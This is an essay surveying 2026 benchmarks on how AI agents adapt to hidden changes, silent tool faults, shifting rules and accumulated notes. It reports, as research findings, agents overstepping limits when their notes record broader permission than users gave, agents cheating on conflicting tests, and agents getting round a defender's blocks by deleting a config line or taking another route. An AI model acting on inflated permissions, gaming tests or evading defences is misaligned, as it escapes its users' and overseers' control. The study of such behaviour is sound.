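Ordinary training with GRPO improved the model's success on original tasks more than on changed ones, widening the gap between them. Its success rate on changed tasks remained about a fifth of its rate on original tasks, as it had been before training. Paired training, which included practice with hidden changes, raised that proportion to about half. It also helped the larger Qwen3-14B, which succeeded on 35.5% of changed tasks after paired training, compared with 24.6% after ordinary training.

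In the last row of the table, the model must also label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding this instruction to the paired model's prompt, without changing its weights, raised its success on changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%. Training with the instruction from the start raised success to 37.9%.

Rewarding the labels was less useful. One scheme rewarded the model for trying new fixes after a command it had labelled as diagnosis or revision. The model then diagnosed or revised soon after a failure in 88.2% of cases, up from 31.5%, but its success rate on changed tasks fell to 25.1%.

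The trained weights are a heritable change that passes on a better ability to adapt in context. Training happened before the tests, so these results do not cover weight updates during deployment. How general the ability is remains uncertain. The test tasks were new to the model, but the same pipeline produced the hidden changes for both training and testing, so the model may have learned what AGNI's changes tend to look like. On TB-Lite, whose tasks came from a separate source, paired training raised success on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

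### Why the gap is not a natural rate

The 30.7-point average on ET-eval measures the damage done by selected changes, not ordinary ones. Most changes to a computer do not affect the task at hand, and AGNI discards those. It also uses prompts designed to produce changes that will trip up weaker or careless agents. Singh and colleagues then grouped the remaining pairs by the difficulty of the task, the harm done by the change and the realism of the change, and sampled across the groups, so the average also depends on the mix they chose.

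Requiring GPT-5.5 to succeed at least once excludes the hardest changes, those that defeated it in all eight attempts. Some of these must have been possible to overcome, because AGNI confirms that an adapted solution works before testing whether GPT-5.5 can find one unaided. The study therefore gives no upper limit on how much a hidden change can hinder an agent like GPT-5.5, and it leaves out the changes a defender would most like to identify. It also cannot show how many of them a newer model would overcome. GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in the study, and GPT-6 Astra had far surpassed it on ARC-AGI-3 by September.

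AGNI derived its assumptions from GPT-5.5's attempts, but the changes seem to have affected other models' strategies too. The other models used the affected tool or file in at least 90.7% of their runs on changed tasks, and few successful runs avoided it.

The obstacles also differed from real defences in that the agent had the access to remove many of them. In one task, a line in a configuration file stopped the package installer from searching for packages, and the successful agent deleted the line. In another, a script blocked one way of starting a server, and the agent started it another way. The study rightly counts both as adaptation, but a competent defender would try to put the setting out of the agent's reach and block the operation itself, whichever command the agent used. The change was also in place from the start and stayed the same, so the agent did not have to revise a correct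 diagnosis.

### Silent faults and dead ends

AGNI's tasks always have a solution, but a defender may leave none. ToolMaze, a June benchmark from *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), includes some tasks with no solution. It uses 270 simulated tools, such as weather lookups and flight bookings. In each disturbed task, one tool fails. It may return an error message or silently return wrong data in the right format, such as a negative number of items in stock. The fault either clears after the first call or persists.

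GPT-5.5 completed 70.0% of undisturbed tasks and 31.2% of disturbed ones. Silent faults lowered completion rates the most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of undisturbed tasks, 49.0% with a temporary error message and 27.0% with a permanent one, but only about 6% with either kind of silent fault. This fits the evidence from AGNI that a strong model has the most trouble with changes it does not notice.

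Adding a general warning to the prompt that tools might fail or return bad data, with an outline of what to do, raised Sonnet's success rate with silent faults above 25% and GPT-5.5's average to 43.6%. GPT-5.5 recovered about a third of its loss, less than any model recovered in the AGNI study, where the note described the exact change. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a general warning helps much less than a description of the specific change.

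When a tool fails permanently and no other route exists, ToolMaze counts an attempt as successful if the agent stops and reports the problem. With a permanent error message, GPT-5.5 did this in 9% of such tasks and Sonnet in 6%. These rates are low partly because the standard prompt instructed agents to complete every step and did not mention stopping. With the warning, which did mention stopping, the rate for a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, rose from 1% to 27%.

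The harness can supply some of the missing judgment. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) added software that detects a failed tool call and gives the model a note on whether to retry, correct the call or stop. On ToolMaze's visible errors, the note raised success by 14.2 points for open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The software adds a note only when it detects a failure, so it offers little protection against a tool that returns wrong data without an error.

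## Rules that change without notice

The hidden changes in the terminal tasks were in place before the agent started work. A defender can also change a system while an agent is using it, after the agent has learned how the system responds. The agent then has evidence that used to be correct but is now wrong, and it has to infer the unannounced change from its results.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) tests this ability in 256 simulated decision tasks from finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing.

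### One episode from start to finish

In one episode the agent supervises a production schedule. Each case is a work order described by eight numerical fields, such as the labour hours remaining and the trend in the line's output. The agent chooses one of four actions, from mildest to strongest: keep the current sequence, resequence the order within its line, authorize overtime, or reroute the order elsewhere. A hidden rule gives each action a utility between about −0.33 and 0.98. Only three of the eight fields affect these utilities, and the agent has to find out which.

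The episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent may send up to 16 probes, which are cases of its own design, and see the utility of all four actions for each. Probes don't affect its score, whereas in bandit problems each test of an option uses up a turn. The agent then receives the batch, chooses its actions and sees the resulting utility.

The rule changes after batch 5, 6 or 7. One relevant field stops mattering and another replaces it, while the effect of a second relevant field reverses. The prompt doesn't specify when the change happens, but it warns that the rule "may or may not change" and that a sharp fall in utility could be a sign.

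A made-up version shows how old evidence misleads. Suppose that every field runs from −1 to 1 and that the rule at first is

score = 0.4 × labour − 0.4 × output trend + 0.2 × machine recovery time

A score above 0.5 calls for rerouting, 0 to 0.5 for overtime, −0.5 to 0 for resequencing, and anything lower for leaving the order alone. The rule then becomes

score = 0.4 × labour + 0.4 × output trend + 0.2 × forecast downtime

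An order might have labour at 0.5, output trend at −1, recovery time at 0.5 and forecast downtime at −0.5. Under the old rule its score is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the agent should reroute it, which earns 0.78 by the benchmark's utility formula. Under the new rule its score is 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.3, so resequencing is best, and rerouting earns −0.33, the lowest possible utility.

The agent's earlier probes are still in its context, and they all suggest that falling output calls for stronger action. If the agent fits one rule to all its probes, it will give the old ones as much weight as the new ones. To learn the new rule, the agent has to decide when the change happened and disregard the probes from before it.

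### Calibrated accuracy and change recognition

Calibrated accuracy gives partial credit for choices that are nearly right. For each case, the chosen action's utility becomes a share of the distance from the worst action to the best. If p is the agent's average share and b is the average share from choosing at random, then

calibrated accuracy = (p − b) / (1 − b)

Calibrated accuracy is scaled so that random choice scores 0% on average and perfect choice scores 100%. If random choice earned a share of 0.32 and an agent earned 0.75, the agent's calibrated accuracy would be 63%.

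To measure change recognition, the researchers ask the agent which fields matter and in which direction, once just before the change and once at the end. The differences between its two answers are its account of what changed. The true change always has three parts, namely the field that dropped out, the field that replaced it and the reversal, so

change recognition = 2 × correct parts / (parts reported + 3)

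An agent that reports the replacement correctly but misses the reversal scores 2 × 2 / (2 + 3), or 80%. One that suspects a change but can't identify any part of it scores zero.

### Results for eight models

The last column of the table shows the share of episodes in which a model gave the same answer before and after the rule changed.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognition | Probes per episode | Identical answers |
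|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3% | 63.7% | 88 | 12.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 47.6% | 99 | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 44.5% | 113 | 29.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 25.9% | 42 | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 10.0% | 23 | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 10.3% | 13 | 44.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 13.8% | 8 | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 6.3% | 5 | 33.3% |

The two weakest models did little better than chance even before the change. The other six lost an average of 26.9 points of accuracy in the first batch after it. In the last two batches they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

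The study did not include the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-6 Astra, which was already out, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It also included no Claude models, not even Claude Fable 5, which the software developer Simon Willison describes as Astra's competitor. Astra did far better than earlier models on ARC-AGI-3, so these scores are a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026.

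### What lowers the scores

Wang, Lai and colleagues also changed one feature of the benchmark at a time. They left Gemini out of these runs, and their main averages cover six of the other seven models.

When the rule never changed, calibrated accuracy rose by 6.2 points on average. DeepSeek gained 14.7 points, but GPT-6 Sol gained only 0.6. The researchers attribute Sol's small gain to its already being close to the best it could do with a stable rule. Sol also explored less when the rule stayed the same, sending 57 probes per episode instead of 99, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit.

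Forcing agents to probe before every batch lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on average. GPT-6 Luna went from 23 to 68 probes per episode, and its accuracy fell by 2.8 points, while Sol's fell by 7.9.

The researchers conclude that recognizing the change matters more than the amount of exploration. The four best models rank in the same order on accuracy and change recognition, whereas DeepSeek sent the most probes and came third. Across all eight models, however, calibrated accuracy correlates almost equally with change recognition (0.93) and the number of probes (0.92). Forced probing is better evidence because the researchers set a minimum number of probes themselves. Making weak models probe more did not make them perform as well as strong ones.

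One likely reason is that a probe helps only if the rules the agent is still considering predict different results. After a suspected change, the most useful probe is often an exact repeat of an old one, because any difference in the utilities proves that the rule has changed. Sol and Qwen3.8-27B were considerably better at recognizing changes in episodes where they repeated more old probes. But the agent still has to interpret the results. DeepSeek repeated 16 old probes per episode and Gemini only 10, yet Gemini recognized more of the changes.

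The benchmark's harness also puts agents at a disadvantage. By default, it deletes the cases in each finished batch and the agent's choices from the context. The agent keeps its own probes and a list of the utilities it earned but can't see which orders earned them. An agent in ordinary use would normally still have that history, at least until its harness summarized it.

Leaving the past cases in the context raised calibrated accuracy by 9.4 points on average. DeepSeek gained 17.5 points and reached 70.3%, above Gemini's score in the default setting. Hiding the cases explains a good part of the low accuracy, but not the low change recognition, which averaged 22.6% across the seven models with cases hidden and 20.7% with them visible. The extra cases help an agent learn a rule, but many date from before the change. Qwen3.8-27B lost 3.9 points. It sent fewer than half as many probes and almost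 stopped repeating old ones, so it probably relied on outdated cases.

### Failing to notice and failing to respond

An agent can fail to notice a change and keep treating the old rule as valid, or it can fail to respond, meaning that it has the evidence and may even have remarked on it but does not change its behaviour to fit. The identical answers in the table suggest that failing to notice is common among weaker models, though a model that never understood the first rule might also repeat itself.

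GPT-6 Sol responded only partly to the rule change in its run on the production schedule. It correctly identified which field had dropped out and which had replaced it. Just after the change, it sent two probes that differed only in the output trend. With the higher trend, the utility of overtime rose from −0.08 to 0.12 and that of resequencing fell from 0.67 to 0.51, so rising output now called for stronger action. Sol nevertheless rerouted an order with sharply falling output, which earned −0.33, and at the end it still reported the old direction, in which falling output called for stronger action.

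Other models had the same weakness. Overall, they identified 33.5% of the dropped and added fields but only 10.8% of the reversals. Some of this difference is due to the scoring, which counts a reversal as identified only if the agent had the direction right both before and after it.

Agents can also miss a change because they have stopped testing. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a simulated machine that lights up when the right objects are on it. At first the machine needed two particular objects together. After the third success, it switched without notice to needing a single different object. Agents that got the machine to light up again after the switch identified the new rule in 247 of 252 runs. Of the experiment's 51 wrong answers, 46 came from agents that answered after the third success, before seeing the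 new rule at work.

In other experiments, agents get clear evidence of a change but respond to it poorly. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a psychological test from the 1940s in which the sorting rule changes without warning. The agents had three groups of equivalent scheduling tools, and only one group worked at a time. When the working group changed, calls to the old one returned a failure message. To score each agent, Ye took the share of its calls that went to the working group after each change and multiplied these shares together. GPT-5.5 scored 0.14 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.38.

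Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last worked and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86 and DeepSeek's to 0.74, while two weaker models barely improved. The instruction did not reveal when the tools changed, so GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek must already have been able to detect the failures. GPT-5.5's low initial score also understated its ability. The model often called several groups at once, including the one that worked, and so completed 87% of turns even after a switch to a group that had never worked before.

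*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap between what agents see and what they act on. In over 90% of attempts at AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, agents saw documentation for a command that returned the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. Some agents may have avoided it because it looked like cheating, so this result is weaker evidence than Ye's that agents fail to respond.

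### Rules that the harness can retire

A harness can help an agent detect that a rule has changed. This matters most when agents save rules for later runs, because a note written before a change, such as the database migration in *Continual Learning Bench*, can mislead the agent in every later run. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) suggests linking each stored rule to the interactions it came from, so that an agent can revise the rule when new feedback arrives.

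EvoBelief, a system by Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), stores each rule as a testable claim that a certain action, taken under a certain condition, will have a certain result. A new claim cannot direct the agent's plans. To be reused across episodes, it needs support from at least two episodes and two different sets of objects. Under this requirement, Opus 4.7's single win in ka59 would not have been enough to establish its false theory about clicking.

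When a rule fails, EvoBelief first narrows it to the conditions that its remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, EvoBelief suspends the rule but can reinstate it later. If repeated failures leave the rule with no support, EvoBelief retires it. Ordinary code makes these decisions, and the language model's weights don't change.

The researchers tested EvoBelief with Claude Haiku 4.5 in MiniGrid, a simple grid world. In each episode, the agent had 24 steps to unlock a door with one of three keys and lift a box in the room beyond. The blue key worked in the first 20 episodes and the green key in the next 20, but the agent was not told about the switch. The red key matched the door but never worked. Two harder versions added a hidden requirement that stayed the same throughout. The table gives success rates before and after the switch for EvoBelief and for a matched agent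 that used no learned rules.

| Version | No learned rules | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|
| Key switch only | 48.3% → 50.0% | 83.3% → 78.3% |
| Box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty | 0% → 0% | 61.7% → 95.0% |
| Unlocked door needs a second, empty-handed push | 1.7% → 0% | 78.3% → 81.7% |

In the two harder versions, on layouts the researchers had not used during development, EvoBelief succeeded in 69.6% of episodes and the comparison agent in 1.3%.

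EvoBelief did better after the switch in the harder versions because it had spent its early episodes learning everything from scratch, and most of what it learned was still true. In one series, the blue-key rule failed in episodes 21 and 22. The agent succeeded again in episode 24, and the green-key rule passed its test in episode 26. Recovery took several episodes and depended on saved state.

Without deliberate experiments, success across the two harder versions fell from 79.2% to 0.4%. Requiring independent confirmation made much less difference. When rules could guide actions after their first success, the agent solved 68.3% of episodes, compared with 69.6% for the full system on the same layouts. MiniGrid's rules are deterministic, so a second confirmation adds little. The researchers did not test a version that kept using failed rules, so the results do not show how much retiring them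 contributed.

The change EvoBelief faced was also easier to notice than what the agents in AdaExploreBench faced. A key that no longer opens the door immediately contradicts a specific rule, whereas a fall in utility could have several causes. A defender who makes a command fail outright gives a harness like EvoBelief equally clear evidence that its rule is out of date.

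## Learning across a series of related tasks

EvoBelief recovered from the key switch because it kept its rules from one episode to the next. Most agents carry over something simpler, such as the full record of earlier tasks or a file of notes. Three benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents with fixed weights do better on later tasks as this experience accumulates.

### A database that changes halfway

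Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa and colleagues released in June 2026, consists of six series of tasks. Each series has a structure that an agent cannot know from training but can discover as it works. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon products and reviews. The designers gave the columns cryptic names, such as "vrf" for verified purchases, and made the three product groups inconsistent with each other. For example, electronics prices are in whole cents, while the others are in dollars.

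The agent can send up to 15 exploratory queries before each answer. A correct answer scores the fraction of those queries left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero. For example, one question is how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent with no memory of earlier questions might need three queries to find the right table and column, and would then score 12/15, or 0.80. An agent that remembers the names needs one query and scores 0.93.

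After question 20, the designers migrate the database, and part of what the agent has learned becomes outdated. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column remains, so a query that worked for question 5 still runs and returns plausible but outdated prices. The date column for musical instruments also remains, but with 30% of its values missing. These are silent faults, the kind that strong models struggled with most in ToolMaze.

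### Gain and normalized gain

For a single task t, the gain is the reward with memory of earlier tasks minus the reward of the stateless baseline:

gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

If a question is easy, both rewards are high and the difference stays small. But the six series measure reward in different units, including poker winnings and the accuracy of forecasts, so their gains need a common scale:

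normalized gain = (mean stateful reward − mean stateless reward) / (maximum reward − mean stateless reward)

The denominator is the headroom, the most the system could have gained from experience. A system that improves from 0.90 to 0.95 gains only 0.05 but captures half of its headroom.

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 earned a total of 22.05 on the 40 database questions and 8.20 without memory. Its mean rewards were therefore 0.551 and 0.205, and the maximum is 1, so

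normalized gain = (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205) ≈ 0.44

Averaged over all six series, the highest normalized gain was 25.4%. It belonged to Sonnet 4.6 with plain history, a setup that simply leaves the whole record of earlier tasks in the context. The published totals imply the following figures for each series:

| Series | Length | What the agent can learn | Headroom captured |
|---|---|---|---|
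| Sales forecasting | 12 years | Growth rates and price effects across three stores | 71% |
| Database questions | 40 questions | Names, units and gaps in the tables | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels belong to transmitters that are silent for now | 24% |
| Bug fixing | 19 issues | The layout and test commands of two codebases | 23% |
| Disease survival | 20 datasets | How five studies' differing variables relate to survival | 7% |
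| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three kinds of opponent | 3% |

Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of the average gain, which would be 16% without it. In that series, the agent sees one store's sales for one year at a time and loses access to older data unless it has saved them. Much of the gain there may come from having more data to fit rather than from insight into how to forecast.

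### Plain history against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms systems built to manage memory. The fairest test compares systems that use the same model. With GPT-5.4, plain history had a normalized gain of 20.1%, while Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, had 20.2%. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, had 8.6% and cost more than three times as much as either. A notepad that the model edited itself had 7.8%. With Sonnet 4.6, plain history's gain of 25.4% was only slightly above Claude Code's 23.9%, and they list the two as tied on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

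The published margins of error also reflect only the runs with memory. The researchers ran most systems several times with memory, but ran each only once without it. So the results show that elaborate memory did not help much, but they don't establish that plain history is better than the best alternatives. Plain history also has an advantage in short series, where most of the record fits in the context, while an agent that works for months will have to leave some of its record out.

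The models are old by the standards of late 2026. The leaderboard has no entry for Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra or any other model that did well on ARC-AGI-3, so 25.4% is not a good estimate of what current agents gain from experience.

### Holding on to old lessons and learning new ones

Most of the series change partway through, as the database does at question 21. Asawa and colleagues use these changes to split normalized gain into two parts:

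stability = share of first tasks × (stateful − stateless reward on first tasks) / headroom

plasticity = share of later tasks × (stateful − stateless reward on later tasks) / headroom

A "first task" is the first in the series or the first after a change. The agent has had no feedback on the new conditions at that point, so any gain comes from older knowledge that still applies. On later tasks, it can also use what it has learned since the change. "Plasticity" has a narrower meaning here than in biology, where it would cover everything an agent does with fixed weights.

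Stability and plasticity add up to the normalized gain, so systems with similar gains can have different amounts of each. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stability, while plain history and Claude Code relied more on plasticity. ACE and plain history with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability. These scores are based on few tasks. In the database series, only questions 1 and 21 count towards stability, and at question 1 the system has nothing to remember yet.

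A common failure was that agents formed a wrong belief early and kept it, even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. An agent could also make the opposite mistake of giving too much weight to its latest result. In one sales run, the agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After its score barely moved, from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years. In both cases, the agent did not weigh all the evidence together.

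Experience can make an agent perform worse. Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) over 120 poker hands when it played each hand without memory, but 115 when it had a notepad. The opponent switches between three styles of play, so notes about one style may have misled the agent against the next, although the totals alone are not enough to confirm this.

*TEPA* (2026) isolates the effect of stale notes in a simulation whose hidden rules reverse partway through. After the reversal, agents without memory scored 0.309. Agents that added new notes without removing old ones scored 0.210, as did agents that replaced an old note whenever they wrote a new one for the same item. A system that marked contradicted notes as invalid and stopped retrieving them scored 0.950.

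### Ladders of professional work

*Continual Learning Exam* tests learning from experience on more realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five connected assignments. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor design. The agent first lists the bug fixes the team has missed, then investigates one of the bugs, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review, and finally writes a notice about defects in chips already on sale. The later assignments use the list from the first.

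An agent passes a level only if its work satisfies every item on a checklist, and it must pass each level to reach the next. Levels it never reaches count as failures. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels with feedback and one resubmission, but finished only 28 of the 120 ladders (23.3%). Across the 17 systems, the median pass rate fell from 62.5% at the first level to 8.3% at the fifth.

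The levels also get harder, so this fall does not show that agents fail to learn. The average checklist grows from 18.7 items at the first level to 36.8 at the fifth. If an agent satisfied each item independently with the same probability, a 62.5% pass rate at the first level would imply 97.5% per item. The same agent would then pass about 40% of fifth-level assignments and finish 3% of ladders. The actual median is higher, at 8.3% of ladders. Learning could explain the difference, but so could differences in difficulty between ladders, since an agent that finds one level of a ladder easy will often find the next one easy too.

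The same problem affects the most encouraging figures in *Continual Learning Exam*. The median system passed the second level on 55% of the ladders where it had passed the first, and the fifth level on 80% of those where it had passed the fourth. Only ladders that suited the agents remain by the later levels, so the increase does not show that agents improve as they climb. The researchers acknowledge this. Files and application records also carry over between levels, so an agent can build on its earlier work without having retained any lesson from it.

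Feedback and a second submission raised the median system's completion rate by 5.3 percentage points. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 improved most, from 27.0% to 40.2%. The feedback named the category of the problem but not the failed item, so the agent still had to find the mistake. A second attempt would help somewhat even without feedback, so the 5.3 points combine learning from feedback with the benefit of trying again. No run included a second attempt without feedback.

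The design does not separate the effects of learning from those of difficulty. The benchmark's software allows a comparison that would, but the main experiments did not include it. An agent can start partway up a ladder with prepared files from the earlier levels. If agents that had worked through the first two levels did better at the third than agents that started there with the same files, the difference would come from experience.

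### Games that contradict common sense

*Learn2Play Bench*, from October 2026, uses 20 new text games whose rules often contradict ordinary knowledge. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents play most games five times and the five hardest ten times. Ten games stay the same between attempts, while the other ten keep their underlying rules but change their characters, objects or layout.

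The researchers also recruited students, and 21 to 30 of them played each game. The table shows scores as percentages of a reference score for each game. Improvement is a player's average over the last few attempts minus their average over the first few.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
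| Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Average human | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |

The best human result peaked slightly higher than the best agent's, but the agent had a higher average and improved more. The comparison also favours the humans, because their top line combines the best result in each game from more than 20 people, while the agent's figure averages the peaks of three separate trials. The average student scored far below every agent in the table. Opus 5 peaked 7.3 points higher in Claude Code than in OpenCode, so Opus 5.5 might well pass the human record with the same change.

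*Learn2Play Bench* also includes a stateless baseline. Keeping the raw record of earlier attempts raised Opus 5's average score from 36.6 at baseline to 48.2, and Kimi K3's from 31.9 to 48.0. These gains closed roughly 18% and 24% of the gap between the baseline and the maximum score, in the same range as the better results on Continual Learning Bench.

Among six ways of handling memory, raw records gave Kimi K3 its highest peak and its largest improvement. But raw records did not always beat summaries. With Opus 5, EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's prompt after each attempt, had the highest average.

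Some agents learned much more slowly when the visible details changed between attempts. Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the same game repeated, but by only 2.2 when the details changed. Opus 5's improvement fell less, from 4.1 points to 3.5. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini recorded where a successful dish was on the menu without working out why the king liked it. It saved a note to keep serving whichever dish was in that position, although the menu changed and the king had already rejected dishes from that position.

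### How one failure becomes a rule

In the game GemForge, players combine gems to make more valuable ones. During one trial, Opus 5 with EvoTest combined jade with opal and got worthless slag. EvoTest then added an instruction to the prompt never to combine second- or third-tier gems. This ruled out many combinations the agent had never tried, including one that works. Over five attempts, the agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 out of a possible 791.

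The researchers caution that this case does not prove that summarizing causes worse results overall. In another trial, Opus 5 made a similar mistake in OpenCode, which kept the earlier attempts available. After one failed combination, the model concluded that third-tier gems never combine and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points. An agent can use a record of earlier attempts to correct a bad rule, but only if it rereads that record.

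Notes also become too broad when nothing has failed. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had Claude models do minor chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, for a user who told them to stop asking for confirmation. Of the 599 notes the models wrote afterwards, 93% recorded a broader permission than the user had given. In later sessions with much higher stakes, Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66% to 81% of cases when it had such notes and in under 1% when it had no memory. Raw transcripts of the same chores also raised the rate, though usually by less.

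A lesson that is useful on some tasks can do similar damage on others. Liang and colleagues gave agents correct programs with outdated tests, so the right repair was to update the tests. With notes from these tasks, Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of tasks in a benchmark whose tests conflict with the specification, up from 29% without memory. Fable 5 was barely affected, which suggests that a better model can sometimes recognize when an old lesson no longer applies.

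### Copying notes, including their mistakes

Lessons that one agent writes down can help both its copies and other models. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot. The model practised each of 26 tasks for up to 15 episodes and rewrote a short text file of lessons after each episode. The researchers then froze the files and tested the model on 510 other scenes. Its success rate was 81.7% with the files and 46.7% without them. Weaker models also improved when given Astra's files unchanged.

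Astra's files captured about 66% of the headroom, far more than any memory system did on Continual Learning Bench. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and Astra practised on the same kinds of task it later faced. But its note-taking probably helped too. The harness prompted the model to treat measured positions as evidence about one scene, not as commands to repeat in the next scene. The model also kept examples of commands and their outcomes beside its lessons, which makes an overgeneral rule easier to spot.

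General working habits seem to transfer especially well. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined coding tasks that agents solved only after receiving memories from other kinds of coding work. The memories helped mainly by supplying routines, such as inspecting a file before editing it and testing before submitting, and rarely by supplying code for a particular problem.

However, notes that help one model may not suit another. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, swapped notes between two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. One model's accuracy rose by 9.9 points and the other's fell by 13.3. The model that improved was probably Llama, which received the fuller notes. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes had kept 86% of the required evidence and Llama's 65%. Goyal and Ray also tried to repair inherited notes until the new model reached 90%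 of its usual performance. Without the original history, they failed in all 48 cases, since a model can't recover facts from notes that left them out. When they used the history, they succeeded in 34 of 48 cases in one direction of transfer.

The same copying passes on false rules. If the agent that wrote the ban on combining gems had been the parent of a hundred copies, all of them would have started with the ban, and none would have seen the single failure behind it unless the raw record was copied too. Deleting the ban from the parent's file later would not remove it from the copies' files. A developer also cannot rely on reading the notes to find the dangerous ones, because Liang and colleagues found that how broad a note looked did not consistently predict how often it led to unsafe actions.

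A defender who changes a system can therefore mislead many agents at once if those agents share notes about how it used to work. After a blocked attempt, one agent might record that a whole class of methods is useless, and its copies would then not try them. This defence would be fragile, because a single copy that tests a shared note and finds it false can share a correction just as easily.

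## Learning from rewards in context

An agent that avoids a method because of its notes never finds out whether the notes are right. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with trial and reward, have long studied this problem. A reward is a number that rates an attempt without showing what a better one would look like. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses rewards to adjust a model's weights. In the in-context version, the weights stay fixed, and the model reads its earlier attempts and their rewards in the context and, ideally, does better next time. Researchers disagree about whether language models learn from the rewards or improve for some other reason.

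### Bandits and regret

The simplest problem of this kind is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A learner chooses repeatedly among options that pay out at unknown rates, and it sees only the payoff of the option it chose. It has to divide its trials between exploration (trying options to learn more about them) and exploitation (choosing whatever looks best so far).

Regret measures what poor choices cost. If μ* is the average payoff of the best option and μₜ is the average payoff of the option chosen on trial t, then over T trials

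regret = (μ* − μ₁) + (μ* − μ₂) + … + (μ* − μ_T)

Suppose option A pays 1 on 40% of trials, option B pays 1 on 60%, and both otherwise pay nothing. Each choice of A adds 0.2 to the regret. A greedy learner tries both options once and afterwards always picks the one with the higher average so far. If A pays on trial 1 and B does not on trial 2, the averages are 1 and 0. A's average may fall later, but it can't reach 0, so the learner picks A on all eight remaining trials and would keep picking it if there were more. Its regret over the ten trials is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. This unlucky start happens in 16% of runs (0.4 × 0.4).

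A better rule adds a bonus for uncertainty. In a simple version, with n for the number of times the learner has tried an option,

score = average payoff + 1/√n

After the same unlucky start, the learner goes back to B on trial 5:

| After trial | Score of A | Score of B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 + 1.00 = 2.00 | 0.00 + 1.00 = 1.00 | A, pays 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 + 0.71 = 1.21 | 1.00 | A, pays 0 |
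| 4 | 0.33 + 0.58 = 0.91 | 1.00 | B, pays 1 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.50 + 0.71 = 1.21 | B |

If B then gives rewards of 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, its score never drops below A's 0.91, so the learner keeps choosing B. The learner has chosen A three times, so its regret is 0.6. The standard rules of this type, called upper confidence bound (UCB) rules, also increase the bonus slowly with the total number of trials, so the learner never permanently abandons an option.

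### From trained learners to general models

Transformers, the neural networks behind language models, can learn from rewards in context if they are trained to. In algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, a transformer trains on the histories of reinforcement learning agents as they improve. Its weights are then fixed, and it gets better at new tasks as its own history grows. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Is Enough* that the method worked even on bandit problems whose best options were the reverse of those in training, so the transformer had not simply memorized which options give the most reward.

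General-purpose models had no such training, and at first they did badly. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of 100 trials in five runs out of ten. The same happened in 48% of runs with the greedy rule and 2% with UCB. Under some other prompts, GPT-4 kept pressing all five buttons about equally often. The only combination of model and prompt that succeeded was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, room to reason step by step, and a table of each button's average reward that ordinary code had calculated.

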